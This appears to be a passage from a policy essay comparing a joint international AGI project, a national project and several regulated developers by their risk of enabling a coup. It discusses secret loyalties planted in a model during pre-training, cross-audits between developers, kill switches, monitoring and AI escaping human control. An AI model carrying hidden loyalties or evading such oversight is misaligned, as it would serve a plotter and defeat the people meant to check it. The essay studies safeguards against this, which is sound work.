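Exclusive access to the best model is less useful when the next best is close behind. If a president kept the best public model for a few advisers, opponents could use one about three months behind. At the current pace measured by METR, the length of software task that AI can complete grows by a factor of about 1.8 in 93 days. An advantage of that size could help with a propaganda campaign or a court case, but would probably not leave the president's opponents helpless.

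The measured gap understates a plotter's possible advantage in three ways. First, it covers only public models, while a plotter inside a company could use unreleased ones. If the company had a model six months before releasing it, the plotter's lead over open-weight models would grow by six months, to about nine.

Second, a lead can grow quickly during an intelligence explosion. If the leading developer made three years of progress in four months, as Davidson thinks possible, then 93 days at that pace would produce about 2.3 years of ordinary progress. Rivals with similar AI might speed up too, but a developer that started even a few weeks earlier could pull far ahead.

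Third, an equally good model is not enough without the chips to run it. A senator's staff might rent a thousand chips while a company used a million. The company could then run a thousand times as many copies, or let each one work on a problem for much longer.

Small gaps also help some plotters. One of the reports listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each time. Defenders can use such a model to find weaknesses, but a group of officers could use it to hack their own government without help from anyone at a leading company.

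A joint project would probably widen today's gaps between AI developers. MacAskill's limits on training outside the project would prevent American and European companies from supplying nearly equal alternatives to its models. China might still supply them if it stayed outside the treaty. However, American officials would be reluctant to let a Chinese model audit their army's AI, and the treaty would cut off AI trade with countries that broke its rules.

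### Where Davidson and MacAskill disagree

In the AXRP interview, Davidson preferred a carefully designed central project to the current situation when considering only coup risk, because "the status quo is so poor". Few rules constrained the companies, and little prevented the president from demanding AI without safeguards. But he thought several developers under good regulation would probably be safer than any central project.

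Davidson said this in August 2025, before California's disclosure law took effect. That law and similar ones in other states have helped a little, mainly by making it harder for companies to hide how they manage risks, but they do not stop a president from asking a company for an obedient model.

MacAskill tentatively thinks a joint project is the best feasible way to develop superintelligence. He prefers it to regulated private companies mainly because a monopoly would leave more time to manage dangers. A project well ahead of everyone else could pause for a few months at a crucial point, while a company whose rivals are three months behind would lose its whole lead. He also expects closer government involvement to improve security against theft.

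Most of these reasons concern AI escaping human control or foreign governments stealing it. On coups, MacAskill is closer to Davidson than his overall conclusion suggests, since one of his main hesitations about his own plan is that it could concentrate power. He also worries about bureaucracy and poor decisions.

Extra time could also reduce coup risk. Hadshar and Davidson accept that racing leaves developers less time to protect against coups. A joint project with a year's lead could spend three months looking for secret loyalties in a new model. But no competitor would punish it for skipping the search, and its director might prefer to use that time to build a stronger model, so the partners would have to make the search a condition of further training.

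Hadshar and Davidson also expect a monopoly to provide less extra time than it might seem to. China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal American models, so the race between countries could speed up even as the race between American companies ended. They also think governments could regulate the domestic race fairly well, and that companies sometimes compete to be safer. They admit they could be wrong about all of this. They give less weight to slowing down partly because they put the chance of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates.

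Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a good version of either arrangement would be much better than a bad version of the other. The chances of getting a good version of each are linked, because both depend largely on the competence of the US government. An administration that cannot regulate five companies is unlikely to run a monopoly carefully. Partner governments could make a central project less dependent on American competence, an advantage they do not consider in their note.

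Much therefore depends on how likely a national project is if nobody creates a joint one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of a coup is 12% with a national project, 8% with a joint project and 4% with several well-regulated developers. If a national project and well-regulated developers are the only alternatives, the joint project reduces the risk only if the chance of a national project is above 50%. At a 25% chance, the average risk without a joint project is 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4%, or 6%, so the joint project would raise it to 8%. If the developers were poorly regulated and their risk was 10%, the joint project would reduce the risk however likely a national project was.

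Hadshar and Davidson do not think a single project is inevitable. High costs favour fewer developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could split the revenue and both profit. The government could also get the military technology it wanted through contracts with several companies. If they are right, promoting a joint project could cause a merger that would not otherwise happen.

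### Designs between one project and many

Several proposals try to get some of the benefits of a single project without giving it so much power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project limited to pre-training models (the large first stage of training) and testing them for safety. Several private companies would get access to models nearly as good as the project's best, adapt them for particular uses and compete to sell them.

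Giving the project's pre-trained model to several companies for further training would reduce exclusive access, because a bank, a newspaper and an opposition party could each buy capable AI from a different company. The project would still keep its newest model for its own research. The arrangement would do less about secret loyalties, because if the project's director planted one during pre-training, every company would receive it, and later training might not remove it. Partner governments could strengthen the design by inspecting pre-training, since competition between the companies does not provide a check on that stage.

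Hadshar and Davidson mention another way to limit a leader's advantage. A government could require the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power accounts for better methods as well as more chips. Rivals could then never fall more than about a factor of ten behind. The rule would preserve independent developers, but it would also give more people the chance to steal or misuse the weights.

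The philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model would leave AGI development to one or more companies and encourage people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Investors in many countries would have a financial reason to oppose a president who tried to take over a company. If several companies remained, they could also continue to check each other's power.

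Shareholders would offer much less protection if the president became a customer. A contract for an obedient robot army could be very profitable, and owning shares does not include the right to inspect how an AI is trained. Votes could also be more concentrated than ownership. In one illustration of the model, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If a company had 99 million ordinary shares and one million 1,000-vote shares, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would own 1% of the company and have about 91% of the votes. Under the model, votes as well as profits should be widely distributed, but the founders would have to agree to this.

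A proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence goes furthest toward centralisation. An international body would gather most advanced chips at a few monitored sites, and a minority of member governments, perhaps 30%, could switch them off. Individual governments could also attack the sites as a last resort, so the body would put them far from cities.

With nine members, three governments could order a shutdown. In the earlier crisis example, where each of eight partners has an 80% chance of going along with a seizure, there is about a 20% chance that at least three would refuse, compared with a 6% chance of the four refusals needed to block a major decision under MacAskill's plan. The lower threshold helps, but it also lets three governments disrupt everyone else's AI for unrelated reasons. A threat to bomb data centres in the United States would not be very credible, because the United States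 has nuclear weapons.

The international body would start with a strong executive so it could act quickly, and it would monitor everything its AI did in the outside world. This monitoring might reveal a plot, but it could also show the executive what every opponent was asking the AI to do. The proposal limits what the body may use AI for, and member governments would oversee it and appoint its leaders for fixed terms. Even so, its head could become at least as powerful as Dr Reeves during the years when the checks were weakest.

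Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes a single American project for the sake of argument and proposes safeguards for it. Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts that could stop the project. Each major step, including the first use of a new model inside the project, would need approval from a supermajority of the board. Any member of the technical staff could also briefly halt a training run. MacAskill's list of major decisions does not clearly cover internal use, so the partners in a joint project could usefully adopt the supermajority rule.

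These safeguards mainly address loss of control over AI, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the study's scope. The study does list an internal coup among the crises to plan for, and suggests that stopping one might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. These measures could work against the project's director but not against a president who commanded the military. Hastings-Woodhouse would also disconnect the data centres from outside networks for security. This would rule out remote shutdown, so partners would need their own people on site to use a kill switch.

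A joint project could also keep two developers. MacAskill's draft treaty allows it to hire more than one company, so partners could insist on two that share no staff, training data or earlier models. One could be based in a partner country. Each company's AI would audit the other's, and no model could go to the armed forces until both companies had approved it. This would combine Davidson's protection against secret loyalties with foreign governments' ability to resist a president's open demands.

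Using two developers would reduce the project's lead. Dividing the computing power equally would halve the size of its training runs, from three or ten times the size of those that would otherwise happen to one and a half or five times. The companies might also race each other, though the partners could limit this by making each wait for the other's audit. Keeping two developers would be hardest when a rival country seemed close to catching up, because merging them would then look like the quickest way to stay ahead.
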